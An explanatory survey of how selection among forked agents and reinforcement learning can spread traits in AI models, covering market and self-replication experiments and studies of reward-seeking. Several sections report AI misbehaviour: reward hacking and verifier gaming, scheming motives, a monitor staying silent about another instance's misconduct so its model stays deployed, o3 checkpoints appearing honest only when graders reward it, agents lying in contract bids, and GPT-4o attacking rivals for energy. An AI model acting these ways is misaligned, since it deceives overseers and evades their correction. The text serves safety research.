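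The kind of learner mattered most in Stag Hunt. Hunting hare always earns an agent 1 point, while hunting stag earns more, but only if its partner also hunts stag. Starting from roughly even preferences, simple learners ended up hunting hare and anticipating learners ended up hunting stag, so the rules of the game alone don't determine which behaviour spreads.

Copying could make the outcome depend on the starting mix as well. Suppose a shared stag is worth 1.5 points to each hunter and an operator forks agents in proportion to their points. Stag hunters spread only if they meet other stag hunters more than two thirds of the time. With random pairing in a fleet of twelve, eight stag hunters would average 0.95 points each and their share of the fleet would shrink, but nine would average 1.09 and their share would grow, so a single lucky fork could decide which behaviour takes over.

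## Reinforcement learning as selection among runs of one model

Companies also make many runs of one model compete when they train it by reinforcement learning. These runs all use the same weights and leave no copies behind, so the competition is between different ways the model might act.

### One training step

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, for example in eight separate runs.
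2. A grader gives each run a score, the *reward*. In mathematics and programming, the grader is often software that checks the answer.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the run's *advantage*.
4. It changes the weights so that runs with a positive advantage become more likely and runs with a negative advantage become less likely.
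5. It discards the runs and draws new ones from the changed model.

Suppose a model sometimes tests its code before answering and sometimes answers at once. In a group of eight runs, two test their code and both succeed. The other six answer at once, and two of them succeed. Half of the eight runs succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. The average advantage is +1 for testing and −1/3 for answering at once.

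If the training step multiplied each run's probability by 1 + 0.1 × advantage, testing would rise from 25 to 27.5 per cent of runs. This is the replicator equation, with a fitness of 1.1 for testing and 0.967 for answering at once. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so average fitness is 1, and one strategy's share can grow only if the other's shrinks, as with types that compete for a fixed number of slots.

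The model learns nothing from a task when all eight runs get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. If it solves a task 10 per cent of the time, all eight runs fail in 43 per cent of groups.

### Where the match with copying breaks down

Real training adjusts weights, and this makes it harder for rare strategies to spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which borrows from population genetics, gives this formula for one batch of training:

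change in log-weight = learning constant × share of runs × average advantage

A behaviour's log-weight is a number that determines its probability. In the example, the log-weight of testing rises by 0.25 × 1 and that of answering at once falls by 0.75 × 1/3, each multiplied by the learning constant. The replicator equation does not multiply the change in log-weight by the behaviour's share of runs, here 0.25 or 0.75. Under that equation, if the gap in advantage stays the same, a behaviour that starts in 0.1 per cent of runs takes 1.5 times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 1 per cent. Under the training formula, it takes more than nine times as long, because so few runs raise its log-weight.

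A strategy that loses during training keeps a small probability and can return if the tasks change, whereas a pruned lineage with no saved copy is gone. But a strategy too rare to appear in any run can't earn a reward, so it may stay rare even if it would do well.

The model can also get better at a strategy while using it. *Select and Improve* (2026) separates this improvement from selection among strategies learned in earlier training, and finds that selection sometimes matters more. Training could also teach the model to use different strategies for different problems, so one strategy did not have to replace the others.

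The largest difference is that training on one task can change behaviour on others. All of a model's skills use the same weights, so rewarding it for testing code may also make it check its arithmetic. Forking a successful agent leaves other lineages unchanged, but a training step changes every instance that later runs on the new weights. If training gives all of these instances a trait, pruning some of them can't remove it from the rest.

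### Traits that the grader doesn't reward

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived the Price equation for changes during training. The population consists of all possible prompt-answer pairs, and a pair's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A trait of the text itself, such as flattery, has no transmission term, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Its average therefore changes only through its covariance with fitness. Soubki and colleagues use the term *hitchhiker* for a trait that changes in this way but that the reward does not target.

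The first test used an artificial model with 512 prompts and sixteen possible answers to each. Each answer's hidden quality determined its reward, and some answers also had a trait that the grader ignored. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was correct between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. The model earned a reward only for the correct answer, so following the suggestions would help only if they were right more often than the model's own answers.

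The team used 512 questions with wrong hints to measure how far the model deferred to suggestions. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint recommended it with how often it chose that same answer when the hint recommended a different wrong one. The Price equation closely accounted for the change in this measure over 100 training steps.

However, the team calculated fitness from the model's probabilities before and after each step. The equation therefore described a change that had already happened, as it does in biology, and didn't predict the change from the rewards.

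*Beam Model Technical Report* comes closer to a forecast, using measurements from before reinforcement learning, when the model has learned only from example answers. Across 318 training runs, some behaviours became much more or less common. A behaviour's initial frequency and its advantage under the reward together predicted these changes more accurately than its initial frequency alone.

### Different motives can earn the same reward

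A grader sees what an AI does, but several motives may lead to the same action. The *behavioral selection model* describes how training selects among the patterns of thought behind actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses this model to compare motives.

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward for each test its program passes. At least four kinds of motive could lead it to write the same good program:

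| Motive | Reason for passing the tests |
|---|---|
| Doing what the user asked | A program that works also passes |
| Reward-seeking | Passing earns reward |
| Scheming | Reward preserves the agent's influence, which it needs for a long-term goal |
| A collection of habits | Each habit has earned reward on similar tasks |

If every test is correct, agents with any of these motives can earn the same reward. If one of ten tests requires a wrong result, an agent that wants only to write a correct program passes nine. A reward-seeker or a schemer can pass all ten, so training favours them. Developers can reduce this advantage with a form of *inoculation prompting*, in which they tell the model during training to pass every test, including faulty ones. An agent that follows instructions then also passes all ten.

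Which motive develops also depends on how common each one is at the start and how easily the model learns it. Reward-seeking and scheming are both simple in one sense, because a single goal applies to every task. But a schemer must also work out that reward serves its long-term goal, and Redwood Research suggests that this extra reasoning might fade if training never requires it. However, scheming could arise in more ways, because many different long-term goals could lead to it. Limited compute may favour habits over both motives, since an agent with a suitable habit doesn't use tokens to work out what the grader will reward.

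Developers could look for reward-seekers with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A model that cares only about immediate reward should accept, even if its developers then decide not to release it, but one that wants to remain in use would refuse. Removing every model that accepts could therefore favour models that want to remain in use, much as Ofria's test in Avida favoured programs that behaved differently outside it.

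The distinction also matters when one instance monitors another. A reward-seeking monitor has little reason to hide another instance's misconduct if reporting it earns a reward. A monitor that wants its own model to remain in use might stay silent, even if it doesn't care about the other instance for that instance's sake, because a report could lead the developers to withdraw every instance.

### Varied training and general strategies

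*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is an attempt to put numbers on such arguments. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They report that experiments with different training pipelines and models supported it. The framework predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across environments (types of task that each have their own way of earning reward).

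A simpler model in *Physics of RL* helps to explain why variety could have this effect. It divides runs into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. The average reward in one environment is:

average reward = q × S + (1 − q) × L

Here q is the share of runs that reason about reward, S is their average reward, and L is the average reward of the others. Training increases q while S is higher than L. But training also raises L by improving "local skill", the ability to do well in the environment without thinking about reward. L may overtake S before reward-seeking becomes common.

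Suppose reward-seeking runs succeed 60 per cent of the time in any environment, while other runs start at 40 per cent and need 100 rounds of practice in an environment to reach 60. If the developer spends 1,000 rounds on one environment, reward-seeking has an advantage for the first 100 rounds and a disadvantage for the remaining 900. If the developer spends 100 rounds on each of ten environments, reward-seeking has an advantage almost throughout, because the other runs have to learn each environment from scratch.

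This example assumes that the habit of thinking about reward carries over completely to new environments and that local skill doesn't carry over at all. If both carry over equally well, variety gives reward-seeking no special advantage. In *Physics of RL*, the number of environments required for reward-seeking to win rises as its initial frequency falls. Each tenfold reduction in initial frequency multiplies the required number by a roughly constant factor.

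The same argument applies to other habits that are useful in many environments, such as checking one's work and following instructions, so varied training could strengthen them too. Training strengthens reward-seeking more than these habits only where it earns more reward, for example because graders often accept wrong answers. Reward-seeking also can't entirely replace skill at the particular task, since an agent may know that a grader requires a valid proof and still be unable to write one.

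### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, but a model can do either without the other. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a computer game that learned to spin in circles to earn points. The boat hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. A model that avoids cheating only because a grader might catch it is seeking reward without hacking it.

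Counting cheats therefore can't measure reward-seeking, and a model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide, since the model may act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed:

1. They took a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, and made two copies.
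2. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward *list comprehensions*, a compact way to build a list in the Python language, while another authority prefers ordinary loops.
3. They trained the second copy on similar documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies programming tasks and compared how often each used list comprehensions.

The *grader gap* is the first copy's rate minus the second's. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap. Setting the two authorities against each other helps rule out that the model uses list comprehensions merely because the documents mention them, or because it assumes that users want whatever graders want.

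The team applied this method to several checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three features of coding style. Besides the grader, the authorities were the user, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European regulation. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, the gap stayed comparatively flat and near zero. Later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authorities in general.

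The same method produced differences in honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Before these tests, the team taught one copy that graders reward completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. The two copies behaved similarly when they came from an early checkpoint and very differently when they came from a late one. A late checkpoint could therefore appear honest in an evaluation because it believed that the grader was rewarding honesty.

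Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. When Redwood Research trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, the average grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in a version of the model Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. The team also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version favoured.

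These checks make it likely that the method measures something real, but the o3 result comes from a single training run. The late checkpoints had more training of every kind than the early ones, so comparing them can't show whether variety, faulty graders or more practice caused the increase. The result also doesn't show how often the model reasons about graders when nobody has just taught it what they reward.

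### The attempt on Olmo 3

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect during a course on AI safety research. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with software-checked answers. The effect did not appear.

One possible reason is that the two models had different starting points. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" process, in which the behaviours a model already has shape what reinforcement learning strengthens. The training formula has this effect because one of its factors is the share of runs that show a behaviour. If reasoning about graders was initially much rarer in Olmo 3 than in o3, Olmo 3 could have needed far more training before an increase was visible, even if such reasoning was equally useful to both.

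Measurements of a related trait make this plausible. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracked how often the model stated that it was being evaluated. These statements became more common when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply when it learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. In a larger version of the model, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled their frequency. A model can recognise an evaluation without trying to please the grader, but these results show that an earlier stage of training can suppress a trait and that a longer run of reinforcement learning can bring it back.

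The tasks and graders may also have differed. Reward-seeking has little advantage over honest problem-solving when a grader accepts only correct solutions. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to find general logical rules, but the grader checked only whether their output gave the right labels for particular cases. During training, the models stopped looking for rules and listed the labels instead. More such loopholes in o3's training, or a wider range of environments, would fit the theory, but neither result tests this directly.

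In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack its rewards and also began to misbehave on separate tests. This doesn't contradict the failed replication, because the experiment used a different training set-up and reward hacking doesn't require reward-seeking. But it does make it less likely that Olmo models can't learn such behaviour.

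The method may also work less well on Olmo 3. If the model doesn't learn what the invented documents say, or doesn't connect their "graders" with its own situation, its two copies will behave alike whatever its motives are. A researcher could test this by training an Olmo 3 model to please graders and then applying the same method. If the gap stayed small even in that model, the failed replication would be weak evidence about what reinforcement learning had done to the original.

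## Experiments with language models under selection

Selection among forks leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning updates them. In the market experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues published in October 2026, the forks differed only in their system prompts.

### Prompts that compete in a market

The team ran twenty instances of Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 25 rounds in a simple market for arithmetic:

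1. Each instance starts with 1,000 units of money.
2. In every round, all instances get the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earn 100 units for submitting any answer.
3. In the *accuracy market*, a wrong answer costs 500 units and tokens are free. In the *token market*, every token an instance writes costs 1 unit and wrong answers are free.
4. An instance goes bankrupt when its balance falls below zero. The program picks a parent for its replacement at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round, and Claude rewrites the parent's prompt "with variation".

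To break even, an instance had to be right 80 per cent of the time in the accuracy market, or use at most 100 tokens per problem in the token market. At the start, the average instance lost a little over 200 units a round in each market. Neither the instances nor the model that rewrote the prompts had any information about the payments. The instances also had no memory and got no feedback, so they couldn't plan for the market or learn from it.

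A third, *neutral* condition had no money, and the program randomly chose which two instances to replace each round and which prompts to reword. The team ran each condition ten times on the same problems.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| **Accuracy, last round** | **94%** | **10%** | **67%** |
| Tokens per problem, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
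| Tokens per problem, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Instances replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left (of 20) | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final share of the largest lineage | 93% in the token market | | |

Accuracy rose where errors cost money. In the token market, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, which is more surprising because right and wrong answers were equally profitable there.

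Accuracy was a *correlated trait*, meaning it changed only because it was tied to token use, which affected survival. The team had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so the model could work through a long multiplication only by writing out the steps, which used tokens. Across all 1,751 instances, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so selection had not created it.

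Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator".

Charging for tokens need not reduce accuracy. Accuracy suffered in the token market because it charged for tokens while paying for answers without checking them. In the last round, instances in the accuracy market gave 0.21 correct answers per 100 tokens, compared with 0.06 in the token market, so a rule that rewarded success per unit of compute would have favoured the careful prompts. Those prompts would also have been more profitable at the full token price if each correct answer had earned more than about 340 units and wrong answers had earned nothing.

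### Why the neutral runs matter

Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38 to 67 per cent, although nothing rewarded it. This rise was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, so it may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that Claude tends to add advice about careful work whenever it rewrites a prompt. Such a tendency would be a *mutation bias*, in which copying pushes a trait in one direction whichever instances survive. Mutation bias belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

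Language models tend to change texts in particular directions when they rewrite them. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), researchers passed texts along chains of models, each of which rewrote the text it received. Although nobody selected among the texts, properties such as toxicity and length drifted towards typical levels, and this tendency was stronger for toxicity than for length.

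Compared with the neutral runs, the accuracy market ended 27 points higher and the token market 57 points lower. Without that comparison, selection would appear to have raised the accuracy market by 57 points and lowered the token market by 27. The comparison probably overcorrects for the accuracy market, where Claude rewrote fewer than half as many prompts as in the neutral runs. The accuracy market's higher token use, 443 against 383, could be due to chance.

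In eight of the ten token market runs, every final instance descended from one founder. This never happened in the neutral runs, which replaced almost the same number of instances, so turnover can't explain the difference. Part of the difference may still be luck, because the markets drew parents from only five instances at a time, and an instance could reach the top five by chance.

Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of problem, and used a pilot to adjust the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. Each instance also had its own compute budget, so the results can't show what happens when instances share a budget and one lineage's forks can use compute that another lineage saved.

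Engineers already use similar rules on purpose. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), a program copies wealthy agents' prompts, alters the copies, and replaces bankrupt agents. It also guarantees that a new agent wins the first auction it can enter, so no new variant is removed before it has been tested.

### Models that train their own successors

Pilgrim and colleagues' instances needed outside software to copy them. The small language models in Hintze's experiments, published in November 2026, do much of the copying themselves. Each model writes from memory the program that trains its successor, and this text is the model's *genome*. The successor learns to write the text too, and its own offspring inherit any mistakes it makes in the text, as long as the program still works.

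Training uses compute, and every model gets the same budget, B. If training costs C and each offspring costs R, the model leaves:

offspring = (B − C) / R, rounded down

Hintze set B to 40 trillion operations and R to 1 trillion. The software formed each new generation by drawing 100 at random from all the offspring of the previous one. Offspring that couldn't reproduce also took up slots.

The population started from a model that Hintze had made bad at copying itself. Two mutations then spread to every working model:

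| | Training cost (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

Two mutations each deleted a line break, which merged two lines of training settings into one that the program couldn't read and so ignored. Losing these settings made the network slightly wider under the first mutation and raised its learning rate under the second. The first mutation made training use more compute and reduced the number of offspring, but it spread because six times as many of the offspring were exact copies. Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. This was a single population, so it isn't clear how often selection would succeed from the same start.

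### Selection for speed alone

In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents in proportion to 1/C, so selection favored only training that used few resources. One mutant had lost its settings and barely trained. In generation 17, it was chosen as the parent in 99 of 100 draws. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

The budget rule limits this danger, because even a model that used no compute to train would leave only 40 offspring, compared with the ancestor's 24, and would fill a small part of the next generation. Under the 1/C rule, a model that trains with a thousandth of the usual compute gets a thousand times as many draws, so a single sterile mutant can displace all the other models at once. Forking whichever instance finishes first carries a similar risk, since an instance can finish very quickly by doing almost nothing.

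### Drift in content that nobody selects

Hintze next followed three single lineages, each with extra content in its genome. At every step, the software compared several offspring and continued with the best one.

The first genome contained a short story that the program never used. Selection favoured copying that was accurate and used little compute. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and many words, shrinking from 2,141 to 1,282 characters. Drift may not explain all of this, because a shorter text takes less compute to copy. The lineage reduced the compute needed for a copy more than 20,000-fold, partly by losing its attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate words to one another.

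The second genome contained 100 facts, such as the capital of France, and its model could answer questions about all of them. The answers had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had changed and the model answered 84 questions correctly.

The third genome contained a table of instructions for a simple game in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. Selection depended only on the game score, which rose from 47.5 to 100 per cent in 107 steps. Hintze also ran the same search without a language model in 30 simulated lineages, and they improved about as fast, so the improvement came from selection rather than from any skill of the model. Meanwhile, a mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and nothing selected against it. An operator who forks agents only for their scores can likewise expect their use of compute to drift, or to rise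 if it is correlated with higher scores.

### Populations that switched off mutation

A model can also pass on its weights directly, which avoids the need for training. Hintze tested this with models that wrote a program to copy their weights and change a few of them at random. The experiment ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The models' accuracy in the block game rose from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent, then stopped improving.

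At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as broken copies built up. Twelve survived because the line of code that changed the weights acquired two stray characters, "#0", which turned the rest of the line into a comment that the computer skips. From then on, these models copied themselves perfectly. They spread because none of their offspring were broken, but they could no longer improve. In Avida, selection also pushed mutation rates below the best long-term level, though the organisms kept mutating.

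Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of zero. All 80 populations in that version died out, either because copies were broken or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

### Why large models are not on this path

Hintze argues that large, capable models won't soon evolve in these ways. A genome that a model can write from memory is far too short to hold what a large model learns in training. Even Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models in general use, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text.

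The parent would therefore have to teach its offspring by generating text for them to train on. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B. After 2 billion tokens, most of the genomes written by the new model worked, but on standard tests it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. The training took about two days on a powerful data-centre chip. Training a population of 100 better-taught offspring would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

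Models small enough to be practical to teach can't write a working genome. The smallest model that wrote one had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Copying the weights makes teaching unnecessary, but in Hintze's experiments it led to extinction, stagnation or perfect copies that no longer evolved. An untested alternative is for a model to copy its weights exactly and then train each copy further on a collection of texts that the copy inherits and alters.

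These obstacles apply to models that must produce their own successors. An operator's software can start another instance of a large model without retraining it, and the instances can still differ in their prompts, as they did in the arithmetic market. Hintze's argument is therefore a reason to worry less about models that reproduce on their own, but it doesn't reduce the concern about selection among forks.

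### Cooperation over generations

An earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), tested whether selection favours generosity. Twelve agents played a game in which one player gives up some of its wealth and another receives twice that amount. Players never met the same partner again, but they could see how a partner had recently treated others. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

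Average wealth, which rises with generosity, grew over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not grow reliably for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly for GPT-4o. Claude's success depended on how generous the first generation was. First-generation agents gave away at least 50 per cent of their wealth on average in the three runs that succeeded, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed.

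Vallinder and Hughes point out that a mutation bias could explain part of this. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Such a bias could make generosity rise or fall regardless of which agents survived. The evidence for selection is weak. In Claude's best run, survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in six of the ten generations, and chance alone would give about five. But giving reduces an agent's wealth, so without norms that reward it, one would expect fewer than five.

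A neutral version, in which a random half survives, would help separate the two explanations. At the reported $10.21 a run, five such runs with Claude would have cost about $51. Pilgrim and colleagues say their own neutral condition addresses the lack of such a version. Another difference is that Vallinder and Hughes told their agents that the best half would survive, so the agents could plan for selection.

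Newer experiments avoid mutation bias by copying strategies unchanged. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player scores higher by betraying the other, but both score higher if they cooperate than if both betray. Populations of twelve then evolved until one type had taken over, in 500 runs per condition.

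Under drift alone, aggressive players who start with eight of the twelve places would win 67 per cent of the time. Without errors, they won less often than that for every model and style of prompt. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping, they won between 52 and 77 per cent of runs from the same start. Nine of these twelve win rates were below 67 per cent, so aggressive players mostly won because they had started with a majority.

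Group size can reverse the outcome of selection. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude chosen by users with higher payoffs. Selfish attitudes came to dominate in larger groups, and everyone did poorly. The reason is clear in one of their games, in which players contribute to a pot that doubles and is then split equally. A player gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64, so it loses almost twice as much by contributing in the larger group. Agents that share a compute budget face similar incentives when each can use more than its share.

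### Reproduction and self-revision without selection on inherited differences

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, agents on a grid could reproduce once they had gathered enough energy, but every agent had the same system prompt, so they passed on no differences that selection could act on. The experiment therefore shows how existing models behave when energy is scarce, rather than how selection changes them. The researchers attribute the behaviour to training on human text.

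When two agents had 20 units of energy each and no way to get more, GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent. Telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game lowered its attack rate to 17 per cent. Every percentage in this test is a multiple of one sixth, so each version probably had only about six trials, and differences of this size could be due to chance. The experiment could have shown whether attacking or sharing spreads if agents with different prompts had competed on the same grid and passed their prompts on.

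In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) used "evolution" to mean an agent revising itself, and they did not copy or remove any agents. Two agents bid for a contract, and each had private information about its real costs and abilities. A client model chose the winner from their statements alone, and another model checked the statements against the private information. After a session, an agent learned the result and rewrote its own instructions once.

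When their instructions didn't mention deception, the revision raised the six models' win rates from between 2 and 10 per cent to between 20 and 48 per cent. The share of sessions containing a falsehood rose less, from at least 84 per cent to between 90 and 98 per cent. Agents also made false statements in more of their turns; for GPT-5, the share rose from 64 to 78 per cent. Since deception was common from the start, better persuasion may explain much of the improvement in win rates.

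Ying and colleagues also told some agents to win honestly, but this did not give a clean comparison. Two of the three models then made more false claims per session than they did after revising freely, though in fewer of their turns. The set-up also favoured lying. In the published example, one bidder was too slow for the client and the other too expensive, and the client couldn't check what either said. As in the token market, agents were rewarded for claims that nobody verified. Selection among copies might well favour deception under such a rule, but these experiments did not include selection among copies.

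### When a judge picks the training data

Selection can also act on a model's answers. Suppose a model writes six answers to each question, a judge keeps the two it prefers, and the model trains on those two. If the answers differ in some value, such as willingness to gamble, the judge's choices may shift that value in the model even if the judge has no rule about gambling.

The size of the shift follows from the theory of breeding. The best two of six draws from a bell curve lie about 0.95 standard deviations above the average. If the judge's preferences are only partly correlated with the value, the lead shrinks in proportion:

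lead of the kept answers ≈ 0.95 × spread × agreement

Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the answers, and agreement is the correlation between that value and the judge's preferences. If the average willingness to gamble is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, the spread is 0.30 and the agreement is 0.40, then the kept answers average about 0.61. Training moves the model towards that level.

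In short trials with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, the same formula with 1 in place of 0.95 worked well. Forecasts that used only first-round measurements missed the final value by 0.12 on average, while a forecast of no change missed by 0.43. Most of the remaining error arose because the judge's agreement with the value changed as the model's answers changed. This was enough to raise the value in some runs and lower it in others, even when the runs differed only in their random draws. Before forking agents, an operator could make the same two measurements: how much a trait varies among the agents and how closely it follows their scores.

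### How the experiments differ

| Experiment | What successors inherit | What decides which ones continue | Comparison without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic market | A reworded prompt | Profit | Random removal and copying |
| Self-training models | A text that trains them | Number of working offspring | Unselected text in some lineages |
| Gift-giving game | Advice from all survivors | Wealth | None |
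| Prisoner's dilemma | An unchanged type of strategy | Points | Takeover by chance, from starting shares |
| Agents on a grid | The same prompt for all | Energy | None |
| Bidding for contracts | Instructions the agent revises itself | Nothing; all agents continue | None |
| Judge of training answers | Retrained weights | The judge's preference | A forecast of no change |

The arithmetic market most resembles forking and pruning, but Claude reworded every prompt in that market. Forks often inherit an exact copy of the prompt, so they have no mutation bias. Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment, with a neutral condition, in which agents also inherit conversations and files and share one pool of compute.

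## Copying outside the laboratory and the dispute over selfish traits

Companies already run thousands of agents on shared machines, but they do it to get work done and publish little about individual instances. In the best-documented case, in September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds.

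### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the work:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI started groups of agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a list of major questions in mathematics, and on a few others. The agents could run code and send messages within their group.
2. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of each problem. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.
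3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the new solution in their prompts.
4. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used its coding agent, Codex, to combine the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.
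5. When a further-trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens that agents wrote on all the problems. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

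Of the three conditions for natural selection, OpenAI clearly documents only variation, since the groups had different prompts. It moved compute towards the most promising work, but it was choosing among problems rather than types of agent. It doesn't report scoring individual agents, forking the good ones or pruning the bad ones. Ideas passed between groups through prompts, so an idea could spread even if the agent that had it left no forks. The switch to a newer model changed agents without any of them outcompeting the others, so this change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

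Selection among the agents would have had little effect in 88 hours unless pruning was frequent. Suppose one of 10,000 instances had a prompt that left 10 per cent more descendants per round than the others. If the prompt escaped early extinction and spread at that rate, hourly rounds would have taken it to about 30 per cent of the population. With one round a day, it would have had only one or two copies.

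Large teams of agents also write software. Fortune's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor built a web browser this way. In OpenAI's 2026 evaluation, some agents tried to fool their grader. Copies of one model shared this behaviour, and it did not show selection among them.

### Selection by users and firms

Users can also influence which AI systems continue to run. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after people who had become attached to it complained. The models varied, and human preference affected which one survived. But this case doesn't show heredity, because restoring an old model doesn't create a new one that resembles it. In Lo and Zhao's model of restoration, by contrast, the systems that people restore pass their behaviour on to descendants. Attachment would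 have a similar effect if OpenAI trained later models to resemble the one people missed.

All three conditions are easier to find in images that people make with AI. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* examines "remix parties", in which participants use AI to make new versions of one another's images. The images differ, participants build on some more than others, and a remix resembles its parent. The images shifted towards a dominant style of portrait, but the researchers could not tell whether people preferred portraits or the AI models tended to produce them. This is the same problem as mutation bias in reworded prompts. A neutral version, in which the models remix images picked at random, could distinguish between the two explanations. Larger parties produced more novel images, and their remixes differed more from their parents.

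A trait can also spread among instances through text that they read. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives the example of Grok, a chatbot that posts on the social network X and for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler". Redwood Research attributes this to a chance trait that spread from one piece of text to another. The example shows a kind of inheritance, but it doesn't show that instances with this persona left more copies of themselves. The text itself multiplied, so an operator who tracked only forks and pruning would have missed the spread.

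Redwood Research worries that an ambitious goal could spread in the same way through shared memory. The goal might need to arise only once for other instances to pick it up. A test of the agents' motives before deployment would then be a poor guide to their later motives.

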